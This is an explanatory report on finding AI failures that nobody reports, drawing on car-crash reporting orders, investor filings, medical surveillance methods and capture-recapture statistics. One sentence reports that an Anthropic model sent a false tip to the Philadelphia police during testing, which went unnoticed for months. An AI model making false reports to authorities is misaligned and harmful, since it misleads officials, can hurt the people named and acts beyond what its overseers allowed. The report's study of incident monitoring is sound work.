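None of these triggers depends on whether the AI caused the crash. The company needs to know only that the system was in use and that one of the listed outcomes followed. It must report allegations it hasn't verified, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. The order therefore avoids much of the attribution filter, which keeps many other embedded failures from being recorded. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's older early-warning reports covered a death only if someone had already made a claim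 or alleged a defect, and they didn't identify which vehicles had these systems.

However, many of the reported crashes aren't AI failures. If a drunk driver swerves into a car that has driver assistance switched on, and an airbag goes off in either vehicle, the manufacturer of the car with driver assistance has to report the crash. Someone must then work out what the system contributed.

The order still produces far more records than news coverage does. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on driver assistance, which it considers a high estimate, and about 5,400 on automated driving. By comparison, the AI Incident Database had 41 Tesla crashes in total by March 2025. Anyone can download the crash reports, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three details: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened.

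Several reports together can reveal a fault that would be hard to recognise from one crash. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells devices that add driver assistance to ordinary cars. Cars using them had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in five crashes, two of which killed a total of three people. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the regulator learned of the crashes not only from mandatory reports but also from a consumer complaint and contact with police. Lambert could find only four of the five crashes in the public data.

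The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June that year, narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. They now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and when several companies know about the same crash, usually only one has to report it. NHTSA says that it often didn't follow up on reports for several days, and that duplicate reports sometimes caused confusion. It estimates that the paperwork will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

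Investigators probably lose little information from the later deadline and the rule on duplicates, but the change on towing excludes a class of driver-assistance crashes from the reports. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had become safer. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA decided in 2026 to keep it in its current form after considering public comments.

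### How data links change what a carmaker reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Others record little about whether driver assistance was on, and their manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

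In an invented example, two carmakers each have 200 reportable driver-assistance crashes in a year. The first learns of 180 through data links to its cars and reports them all. The second relies on owners, news stories and lawsuits. It learns of 40 crashes but reports only 20, because nothing indicates that driver assistance was on in the other 20. The first company appears to have nine times as many crashes, although both have the same number and both have obeyed the order. If the first company then halved its crashes, it would still report 90, four and a half times as many as the second.

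Dividing by the number of cars or miles would account for differences in use, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to supply those figures, and the rates would still be skewed because companies report different fractions of their crashes. For the same reasons, the 5,400 expected reports on automated driving and the 3,700 on driver assistance don't show which is safer. Driver assistance is in millions of privately owned cars, while automated vehicles typically have better data links and their companies must report much smaller crashes.

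Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that a Tesla can't send the company data about a crash that destroys its communications equipment, so Tesla's safety figures may leave out some of the worst crashes. The company is more likely to hear about a fatal crash than a minor one from the police, the press or a lawyer, but this takes longer, and the company may not learn whether the system was on.

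Like some medical device manufacturers, Tesla has filed reports late. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company had filed several reports months after the crashes, when the rules generally required them within one or five days of learning about a crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. When NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla that October, the agency was still trying to find out whether any earlier crashes remained unreported.

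The order doesn't require companies to report driver assistance that often brakes for no reason until a crash follows, though NHTSA can investigate complaints about it. A slight decline in performance would look much like heavier use, as with drift in a medical device.

A similar rule for benefits offices would need an outcome that someone already records, such as a successful appeal. The rule could require offices to report every decision overturned on appeal if software had scored or flagged the case, even if nobody had shown that the software caused the mistake. It might have drawn attention to MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, while the state was still using it to accuse people. But the rule would miss everyone who didn't appeal, and it wouldn't work for most loan refusals, which nobody formally overturns.

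### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can face legal liability if the filings are misleading. These filings could reveal AI incidents that journalists have missed, but they rarely mention even those the press has already reported.

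In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched for 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, involving 21 listed companies, in each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident. They could identify only four of the incidents (1.3%) in the filings. Another three appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. For 278 incidents the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related. To check their search, they read the full filings for 40 of the incidents that seemed to be missing, and found no mention they had overlooked.

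The few incidents that did appear had mostly affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal action. One cost the property company Zillow about $304 million, and another cost Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, about $478 million. Companies weren't clearly more likely to disclose incidents that caused severe harm, but with only seven disclosed incidents, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

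Allmendinger and colleagues applied a looser test to 1,901 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM. They checked whether any of the company's filings before the incident, or the first one after it, mentioned that type of harm. For 950 incidents (50%), none did. Filings mentioned the type of harm in 67% of cases where a system had failed, made an error or come under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%), which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure.

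Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies' filings had warned of the type of harm before 58% of incidents where the company had supplied the AI system but not used it, and before 24% where it had used the system but not supplied it. This matters for embedded AI because banks, insurers and hospitals often buy their scoring software, so they would usually be in the second group.

These studies don't show that companies broke the law, because an incident that badly hurts one person may not matter to a large company's investors. They also can't show how many failures remain hidden, since both started from incidents already in public databases. Filings also cover only part of the economy. A public benefits office, for example, doesn't file reports to shareholders, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected involved no company registered with the SEC.

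*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include errors that require a company to compensate many customers or otherwise remedy the harm to them. This could cover a credit model that wronged thousands of people, but only after the bank discovered the problem. Banks already report operational failures to their regulators, but the public rarely sees those reports.

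### What a duty to report can achieve

Mandatory reporting helps most when a company knows about a failure and would prefer not to disclose it. It gives the company a legal reason to report the failure and can require it to keep evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's record of its reasoning, and recommends that developers keep activity logs for investigators. A similar rule could require lenders to keep the scores behind their decisions.

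Publishing reports may also encourage companies to prevent harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Confidential reports to a regulator, like those under SB 53, wouldn't create the same public pressure.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe seven choices that the designers of such a system have to make:

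- whether its purpose is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- whether it includes hazards and near misses as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters can be anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report, from sharing the information to taking regulatory action.

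The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices in designing a reporting system. People are more willing to admit mistakes if they don't expect punishment, but accountability may require fines. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to both encourage openness and enforce accountability, and suggest that AI may need a separate system for each. Hoefer raises the same problem with the White House process, because a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI recommends trying out legal protections for developers that report early.

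Wei and Heim also see advantages in collecting reports from many kinds of people. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the American aviation regulator, far above the median of 6% in the drug studies. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The rate is probably high in large part because a bird strike is much easier to notice than a bad score. Still, an ombudsman may receive complaints that never reach the software company, and the company may know that a dozen other offices use the same faulty version.

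Mandatory reporting can cover only failures that someone has detected, and even the leading AI developers can be slow to detect what their own models do. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. According to Hoefer, the company didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring disclosure within a day of discovery would have shortened that delay by at most a week or two.

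A reporting duty that applies only once a company learns of an incident can discourage companies from looking for incidents. NHTSA requires companies to pass on new information they receive about a crash, but not to look for it. A carmaker that installs better data links will have more crashes to report, and a lender that audits its refusals may discover failures it would then have to disclose. If the lender never checks, it can comply fully without reporting anything. To limit this problem, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

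## Choosing a way to look for failures instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance can find harm that nobody has reported. It also provides a denominator, because it starts from a defined list. Medicine has several ways of doing this, and researchers have measured how much more harm some of them find than voluntary reporting does.

### Recruiting and training people to report

The smallest step beyond waiting for reports is to choose who sends them. The FDA does this through MedSun, the network it built after GAO's survey of hospitals. FDA's *About MedSun* describes a programme that began in 2002, with trained representatives at more than 350 sites, mostly hospitals. The representatives work in departments such as nursing, risk management and biomedical engineering. When they report a problem, the FDA contacts them to find out more.

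Before MedSun, the FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital, or one for every 22 hospitals, according to an update to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997). Sites in the MedSun network each send about 7.5 a year, which is about 170 times as many if the earlier figure is also annual.

An ordinary hospital wouldn't necessarily report 170 times as much if it joined. According to Drug Topics' *FDA strengthens medical device monitoring*, the FDA recruited hospitals with at least 100 beds and trained them to identify and report problems. Large hospitals have more devices that can fail, and those that agree to take part are probably more willing than most to report problems. The figures also don't show what share of their device problems these hospitals report.

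Even so, a few good reports can be very useful. MedSun reports have often given the FDA its first sign of a problem, though they would make up only around one in a thousand of the device reports it receives. At 7.5 reports each, 350 sites would send about 2,600 a year, while the FDA now receives 2 to 4 million a year, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

A similar network for AI might recruit 50 benefits offices and train two people in each, one who handles appeals and one who looks after the software. The trainees would first need a list of the AI their office uses. The network would mainly require staff time, both in the offices and at the organisation that follows up their reports.

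Training can help staff attribute an error to AI and know where to report it, but it can't help them recognise a wrongful refusal that looks exactly like a justified one. A small network may also miss less common products. If one office in 50 uses a particular fraud score, a random sample of 50 offices has a 36% chance of including none that use it.

### Reviewing a sample of records

Reviewers can read the records of randomly chosen patients to find harm that staff never reported. Because reading every page is slow, many hospitals use the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed in 2003. Two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, scan each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they look for signs of harm, and a doctor makes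 the final judgement.

Classen, Resar and colleagues compared the Global Trigger Tool with two cheaper methods in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011). They used the records of 795 patients admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004.

| Method | Harmful events found |
|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 |
| Automated search of the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge | 35 |
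| The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems | 4 |

The three methods found 393 events in total, and a third of admissions involved at least one. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so indifference probably doesn't explain why there were only four voluntary reports.

Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended injury that medical care had contributed to, if it led to death or to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital. They didn't ask whether the injury was preventable. A nurse who regards a known side effect as a normal part of treatment may not report it.

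The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported the same problem in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Its reviewers had already identified 299 harmful events among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The inspector general then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded.

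The hospitals gave information on 266 of the events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Their systems had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%. Staff hadn't considered nearly half of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones.

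A 2012 report by the inspector general found that hospitals missed 86% of harmful events, according to TechTarget. Some of the apparent improvement since then may come from a change in what counted as captured. The 2012 report covered incident reporting systems, while the newer one also included other kinds of surveillance.

Anyone reviewing AI decisions should decide what counts as harm before starting the review. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment and restores the money two months later might regard this as a routine correction, even if the claimant fell behind on rent in the meantime.

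To review a fraud score, the office could draw a random sample of the claims it had scored and look for triggers such as these:

- the office later reversed its decision
- a payment stopped and restarted within three months
- a member of staff overrode the score
- the claimant's documents contradict the data the model used.

A second reviewer would then read the whole file of any claim with a trigger and judge whether the claimant was harmed and whether the score contributed.

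Reviewing a random sample of records doesn't have to take much staff time. A 650-bed Swedish hospital reviewed 20 random records a month for four years (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014, *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*). A benefits office could review 20 claims a month with 20 hours of staff time if two people each spent half an hour on every claim.

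But 20 files a month will often miss a rare failure. If the score harms one claimant in 500, a year's sample of 240 files has a 62% chance of containing no such case. Software can help by searching every file for triggers. Hospitals have tried this with electronic health records, and *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* reviews the approach.

Suppose the office scores 100,000 claims a year and harms 200 claimants. Software finds triggers in 2,000 files, including those of 150 harmed claimants. If reviewers read 240 of those 2,000 files each year, they should find about 18 harmed claimants, whereas a random sample of 240 from all the claims would include about one every two years. The office should still review some files at random, because the other 50 harmed claimants have no trigger in their files and may include a kind of failure nobody has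 thought of.

Automated searches also produce false alarms, which are a bigger problem when harm is rare. At one hospital, Classen and colleagues tested a more extensive search of diagnosis codes that found 47% of the harmed patients but also flagged 10% of the unharmed ones. If a third of 1,000 patients had been harmed, this search would flag about 155 patients correctly and 66 wrongly. If only ten had been harmed, it would flag about five correctly and 98 wrongly. Most AI decisions probably cause harm less often than a hospital stay does, so someone has to check what the software flags.

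Reviewers don't always agree with each other either. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which people using the Global Trigger Tool agreed on 83–94% of judgements. After correcting for agreement expected by chance, their average score was 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People reviewing AI decisions may agree less, because they also have to judge how much the AI contributed.

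The main limit is that a file contains only what someone put in it. If the office didn't keep the score, reviewers may be able to find the harm but not connect it to AI.

### Linking records of AI use to later outcomes

Analysts can check millions of people for harm if they can match records of who was exposed to a product with records of what happened to those people afterwards. They compare the rate of harm among exposed people with the rate among similar people who weren't exposed, or among the same people at other times. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which supplied the true rates for judging VAERS, works this way.

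The FDA's Sentinel System does the same for drugs, mostly using insurance claims. It currently receives new data on about 138.7 million people, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, and 123 of its drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions.

"Contributed to discussions" is a generous measure of success. Of 87 completed studies, ten informed a change to a drug's label, and after 27 the FDA concluded that it needed to do nothing more. Linked records can also cover a huge number of people and still lack the outcome that matters. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's standard tools inadequate for 333 of 579 safety concerns, mainly because insurance claims lack the necessary detail.

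Active surveillance of medical devices has lagged far behind that of drugs. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to include devices, but GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) found that the agency had not yet started monitoring any. The agency planned to begin by the end of that year with two devices, a tube for examining the small intestine and robotic equipment for removing gallbladders.

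One of the main obstacles is that patients' records rarely show which device a doctor used. Manufacturers have to put a unique identifier on most devices, but the FDA can't make hospitals copy it into patients' records. A former FDA analyst says in ICIJ's *US government audit identifies 'challenges' in FDA's monitoring of medical devices* that some hospitals record identifiers for implants such as heart valves but not for surgical staples or mesh. In pilot studies without identifiers, researchers took much longer to find the patients who had received a device, and sometimes struggled to find enough of them.

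AI software could be even harder to trace. Federal certification requires health record software to have a field for the identifiers of implants, but not of other devices, so a hospital's records may have nowhere to name a program that reads scans. AI software also changes more often than a heart valve does. One version might work well and the next badly, so the record needs to include the version as well as the product.

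A useful log would record the time, input, output and software version, as well as whom the software scored and what staff then decided. Someone would then have to link the log to records of later events, such as appeals or diagnoses.

An overturn rate that combines two versions of a model can hide a difference between them. In an invented example, a benefits office replaces version 3 of its fraud model with version 4 in July. Version 3 flagged 10,000 claims in the first half of the year, and appeals overturned 400 of the resulting decisions (4%). Version 4 flagged 10,000 in the second half, and appeals overturned 900 (9%). The rate for the whole year is 6.5%, which might not alarm anyone, but the rate for version 4 was more than double that for version 3. If the office had also changed its rules in July, analysts could compare it with an office that changed its rules at the same time but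 kept version 3, to help separate the effect of the new model from that of the new rules.

The necessary logs can be hard to collect in one place because different parts of an AI system often run on different computers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list this among the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which they compiled for NIST, the American standards agency, from three workshops and 87 papers. The paper focuses on generative AI, but a hospital that buys a score from one company and runs it inside another company's records software may have the same problem.

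The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a crash but might be too short for a benefits decision, since the Dutch tax authority was accusing innocent parents for about five years before the scandal became public.

### Comparing performance over time and between sites

A registry collects the same information about a type of product from many places, so that analysts can notice when one product or site does worse than the others. According to GAO, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, has used implant registries and patients' health records to find devices whose recipients needed repeat surgery unusually often. Registries for AI are newer. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which lets hospitals compare an AI program's findings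 with their radiologists' reports and with results elsewhere.

Pooling data across hospitals can reveal a decline that one hospital would struggle to detect. The invented program from earlier should find 90 of every 100 tumours. Suppose a hospital scans 50 patients with tumours a year and investigates if the program misses ten or more of them. While the program works as advertised, the hospital has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each year. If the program gets worse and finds only 80 of every 100, the hospital has a 56% chance of noticing that year.

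Suppose 20 such hospitals share their data and all install the new scanners that caused the decline. Their combined expected misses rise from 100 a year to 200. An alarm set at 130 misses a year would almost certainly detect the change and would rarely go off by mistake.

But if only one of the 20 hospitals installed the new scanners, total misses would rise from 100 to about 105, which looks like ordinary variation. Analysts therefore also have to examine each hospital separately, which brings back the false alarms. With 200 hospitals and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each, they should expect to investigate five hospitals a year where nothing has changed.

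This assumes that someone knows which patients had tumours. A radiologist's report isn't a perfect guide, because a radiologist who trusted the program may have missed the same tumour, and the report and the program will then agree. To count such errors, the registry needs later diagnoses, which may take years and come from a different hospital. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

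A registry can meanwhile monitor the program's inputs for drift, such as older patients or images from a new scanner. This gives an earlier warning, but a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the program worse. Monitoring for drift also won't reveal that a program has always worked poorly for one group of patients. To find that, analysts would have to compare its results between groups.

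In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. The request didn't require manufacturers to do anything. In 2026 the agency also asked for input on how some medical software that the law doesn't count as a device affects patients. A registry of devices would leave this software out.

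Article 72 of the EU's AI Act goes further and will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. Some of the data will come from deployers, the organisations that use the systems. For example, a bank could send figures on late payments to the company that built its credit model, but only for applicants the bank accepted. Providers will also do the monitoring themselves, and they may not want to find a problem.

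### Asking people what happened to them

Interviewers can ask people directly whether a product has harmed them. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with voluntary reports for two kinds of eye drops. Callers in Peru phoned patients up to three times over the first two months. They recorded 94 adverse reactions among 246 people who used glaucoma drops and 35 among 212 who used artificial tears.

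The manufacturer had received only 75 voluntary reports about the glaucoma drops and 26 about the artificial tears, from several countries over five and a half years. Per daily dose, the calls found about 17,000 times as many reactions as the voluntary reports did for the glaucoma drops, and 28,000 times as many for the artificial tears.

Multiplying voluntary reports by these numbers would be a mistake, because the true gap for serious reactions could be far smaller. Every reaction the callers recorded was mild, and most were irritation or a burning sensation. Of the 75 voluntary reports about the glaucoma drops, 18 described something moderate or severe. The calls also covered only the first weeks of treatment, and patients whose eyes sting may get used to it or stop taking the drops.

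The calls worked because the callers knew which patients had the drops, and the patients knew it too. A survey about AI of a random sample of the public has neither advantage. Suppose it reaches 10,000 adults, 100 of whom lost a loan or a benefit because of an AI error, but only five of those 100 know that AI was involved. Another 40 people blame an algorithm for a decision that was correct or that a person made. The survey would count 45 cases, only five of them real, and would miss 95 real ones.

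A better survey would ask about events instead of causes. Most people can say whether a benefits office stopped their payments and later restored them, even if they have never heard of a fraud score. With respondents' permission, researchers could check whether software had flagged the claim. If the office cooperated, researchers could also draw the sample from its log of scored claims, which would be closer to what the callers in Peru did.

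Surveys can reveal consequences that don't appear in any office's records, such as borrowing from a relative or skipping medication to pay the rent. But interviews are expensive, and people who have lost their homes are among the hardest to reach. Pop-up surveys on websites are cheaper, but a participant in one of the NIST workshops expected people to ignore them unless they were unhappy. Surveys also can't reveal a lost job interview if the applicant never learned that she would otherwise have had one.

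Chatbot users may not want to describe a conversation about suicide to a stranger, so a provider's logs may be a better place to look.

### Privacy, cost and cooperation

Most of these methods need personal data, often about people at a bad moment in their lives. The FDA's planned device system reduces the privacy risk by having each health organisation analyse patients' records on its own computers and share only the totals. Benefits offices could do the same, though a total of one in a small town may still identify someone. This arrangement helps less when one organisation holds the scores and another holds the outcomes, because someone first has to match the people in the two sets of records.

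Rao and colleagues describe legal obstacles too. A company's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing anything. Companies could also use privacy as an excuse to withhold records. An independent body with legal access to the records could check whether a refusal was justified, without publishing the records.

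Reviewing 20 files a month takes a few days' work, whereas the FDA expects its active surveillance of devices to cost $8 million a year. It estimates that each organisation supplying data will cost $600,000 to $1 million a year, so eight to 13 of them would use up the full $8 million. The agency had set aside $5 million and asked Congress for another $3 million, which ICIJ reports it didn't get. Much of the expense comes from trying to reconstruct who received what. Recording this in an AI log from the start would avoid some of that expense.

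The hardest problem is that the organisation using the AI usually controls the files, the logs and the outcome data. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These are experts' impressions, and Rao and colleagues didn't measure how common each obstacle is. But the impressions fit the evidence from medical devices, where manufacturers identified the problem behind 96% of recalls between 2020 and 2024.

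An inspector with legal powers can sometimes find what a company hasn't disclosed. In 2023 an FDA investigator visited a company that made warming blankets and found that some had overheated and burned people. The company hadn't reported the burns and had no proper procedure for reporting them. It recalled the blankets in December 2024, according to GAO. Inspectors could examine a lender's complaints and appeals in the same way, but they would need staff and expertise, and the FDA already struggles to find enough people to oversee recalls.

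Organizations can find unreported failures in records they already hold once they have a reason to look. Matias and Zhang describe how, after the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The developers had their own logs and knew what to search for. A benefits office that read about MiDAS could similarly check how many of its own automated fraud findings were overturned on appeal.

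Finding harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Of 48 harmful events that hospitals had recorded and for which the inspector general had enough information, they investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. An office that starts looking for AI failures should decide beforehand who will receive the results and who can switch the system off.

### Which method suits which system

The best place to start depends on what the system produces. Reviewers can check written summaries one file at a time, but a bias in risk scores may be visible only in the scores of thousands of people.

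| Embedded system | Where to start | What it requires | What it will still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that reads medical scans | A registry that compares results between hospitals | Later diagnoses, and the software version used for each scan | Tumours that another hospital finds, or nobody does |
| Hospital risk scores, such as sepsis warnings | Linked records | Every score, including those that raised no alert, and what happened to the patient | Harm that looks like the normal course of an illness |
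| AI scribes and other software that writes records | A review of randomly chosen records | A recording of the appointment, or a patient who can check the text | Errors that neither the reviewer nor the patient recognises |
| Fraud scores for benefits | A review of claims with triggers, plus some chosen at random | Saved scores, appeals and repayments | People who gave up without appealing, if their files contain no trigger |
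| Credit, tenant and hiring scores | Linked records, with a survey of people the system rejected | Access to the company's log and a way to contact applicants | Rejected applicants who would have repaid the loan or done the job well |
| Office software that sorts or routes cases | Recruited and trained sites | A list of the AI in each office, and staff with time to report | Mistakes that look like ordinary delays |

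## Estimating missed failures from overlapping lists

Active surveillance usually requires cooperation from whoever holds the records, such as a hospital or a lender. Capture-recapture can work with lists that already exist. It uses the overlap between two or more lists to estimate how many events are on none of them. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a later catch has marks.

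### The two-list formula

Suppose an ombudsman has a list of 60 people harmed by a benefits score, a legal clinic has a list of 50, and 20 people are on both. The ombudsman's list then contains 40% of the clinic's cases. If the clinic's cases are typical, the ombudsman's list should also contain 40% of everyone harmed. The estimated total is therefore 60 / 0.4 = 150 people, of whom 90 are on at least one list and 60 are on neither.

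In symbols, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the two lists, *m* the number of events on both, and *N* the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m* ÷ *n*₂, should equal the first list's share of the total, *n*₁ ÷ *N*. Rearranging gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

If the overlap is small, one extra match can change the answer a lot, and with no overlap the formula gives no answer at all. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman behaves better with small numbers:

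*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

variance = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)].

The square root of the variance is the standard error. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an approximate 95% range.

Both formulas rest on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same fixed population of events, in the same places and period.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries describe the same event, and every entry is genuine.
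- The lists are independent, so an event on one is no more or less likely to be on the other.
- Every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

If events on one list are more likely than other events to be on the second list, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If they are less likely, the estimate is too high. The estimate is also usually too low when some events are more likely to be listed than others, because conspicuous events tend to get onto both lists and obscure ones onto neither.

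Two lists can't reveal whether they are independent. As Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain, they supply only three counts: events on both lists, on the first alone and on the second alone. That is too few to estimate both the number missing and the strength of the dependence. An analyst can, however, assume a strength and see what follows. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and higher when events on one list are more likely to be on the other. Then

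missing events = odds ratio × (first list only) × (second list only) ÷ (both lists).

In the invented example, the counts are 40, 30 and 20, so the estimated number of people missing from both lists is 60 if the odds ratio is 1 and 120 if it is 2.

### How many AI medical devices have had problems?

Ren and colleagues didn't estimate how many AI devices had problems that appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European safety notices, but their counts are enough for a rough calculation. MAUDE has reports on 52 devices, the European notices cover 41, and 16 devices are in both, so 77 appear at least once. (The paper's text mentions 39 devices with notices, but its table adds up to 41.)

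Chapman's formula gives 53 × 42 ÷ 17 − 1, or about 130 devices. The variance is about 385 and the standard error about 20, so the 95% range is roughly 91 to 168. By this estimate, about 53 devices had a reportable problem that neither source recorded. The estimate counts devices rather than harms, so a device with 300 reports counts the same as a device with one.

The range accounts only for chance. Wrong assumptions could also make the estimate too high or too low. For example, some devices on the FDA's list may not be sold in Europe and so can't have a European notice, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If 10 of the 36 devices found only in MAUDE are sold only in America, the estimate for devices sold in both markets would be about 105 rather than 130.

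Matching errors can matter just as much. If the search had missed four devices that belonged in both sources, the true overlap would be 20 instead of 16, and the estimate would fall to 105. If four of the matches were false, the true overlap would be 12, and the estimate would rise to 170.

Other factors make the estimate too low. A popular device has more chances to fail on both continents. A careful manufacturer probably reports problems to every regulator, and publicity about a fault in one country may prompt reports in another.

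The recalls help to show which direction matters more, because they identify some devices with problems whether or not either source lists them.

| Where the device appeared | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 8 | 8 |
| European notices only | 7 | 18 |
| MAUDE only | 6 | 30 |
| Neither | 22 | 804, with an unknown number of problems |

Manufacturers recalled 43 devices. MAUDE includes 14 of them and the European notices include 15, with eight in both. From these two sources alone, Chapman's formula gives a total of about 26, with a 95% range of 19 to 33, which doesn't include the true figure of 43. The estimate is too low because the two sources overlap more than they would by chance, with an odds ratio of about 4.2 among recalled devices.

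Some recalls may have been for faults too minor to report, in which case those devices shouldn't count. But for the two sources to be independent, this would have to be true of about 17 of the 22 recalled devices found in neither, which is possible but a large share.

### What a third list adds

With the recalls as a third list, 99 devices appear at least once, and there are seven counts instead of three, one for each combination of lists. Analysts usually fit a log-linear model to such counts, which treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. One term sets the overall level, each list has a term for how many devices it includes, and each pair of lists can have a term for how strongly being on one is associated with being on the other.

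With three lists and a term for every pair, the model has seven terms, the same as the number of counts, so it can estimate the dependence between each pair. It still assumes that the dependence between two lists is the same whether or not a device is on the third. Here, that means applying the odds ratio of 4.2 from recalled devices to those that weren't recalled. Among devices that manufacturers didn't recall, 30 were only in MAUDE, 18 only in the European notices and eight in both, so the estimated number on no list is 4.2 × 30 × 18 ÷ 8, or about 283. The total would be about 382, nearly three times the two-list estimate.

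The estimate is very uncertain because several of the counts are below ten. The 95% range for devices on no list runs from about 55 to 1,450. Only 804 devices remain, so the data can't rule out that every device on the FDA's list has had a problem. Adding the third list makes the estimate more credible, since the earlier, more precise one was probably too low, but also makes it almost too vague to use.

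The statistician Anne Chao proposed a way to estimate only the minimum number missing. If many devices appear on only one list and few appear on two, there are probably many more on none. For three lists, the minimum is the square of the number of devices seen exactly once, divided by three times the number seen exactly twice. Here 70 devices appear once and 21 twice, so the estimated minimum is 70² ÷ (3 × 21), or about 78 missing devices. Adding the devices already on the lists gives an estimated total of at least 177.

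Chao's method allows some devices to be much harder to find than others. It estimates a minimum because the hardest ones to find barely affect either count. But it assumes that the lists catch similar numbers of devices overall and don't directly influence each other. The estimated minimum also has some sampling error.

### Why two news-based databases give the wrong answer

Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's AIM could give a wrong estimate of how many AI incidents both have missed, because both depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources probably overlap substantially. An invented example shows how large the error could be.

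Suppose 1,000 visible failures and 9,000 embedded failures occur in a year. Each of two databases has a 50% chance of recording any visible failure and a 1% chance of recording any embedded one. Whether one database records a given failure does not affect the other's chance of recording it.

| | Visible failures | Embedded failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
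| In each database | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| In both | 250 | about 1 | about 251 |

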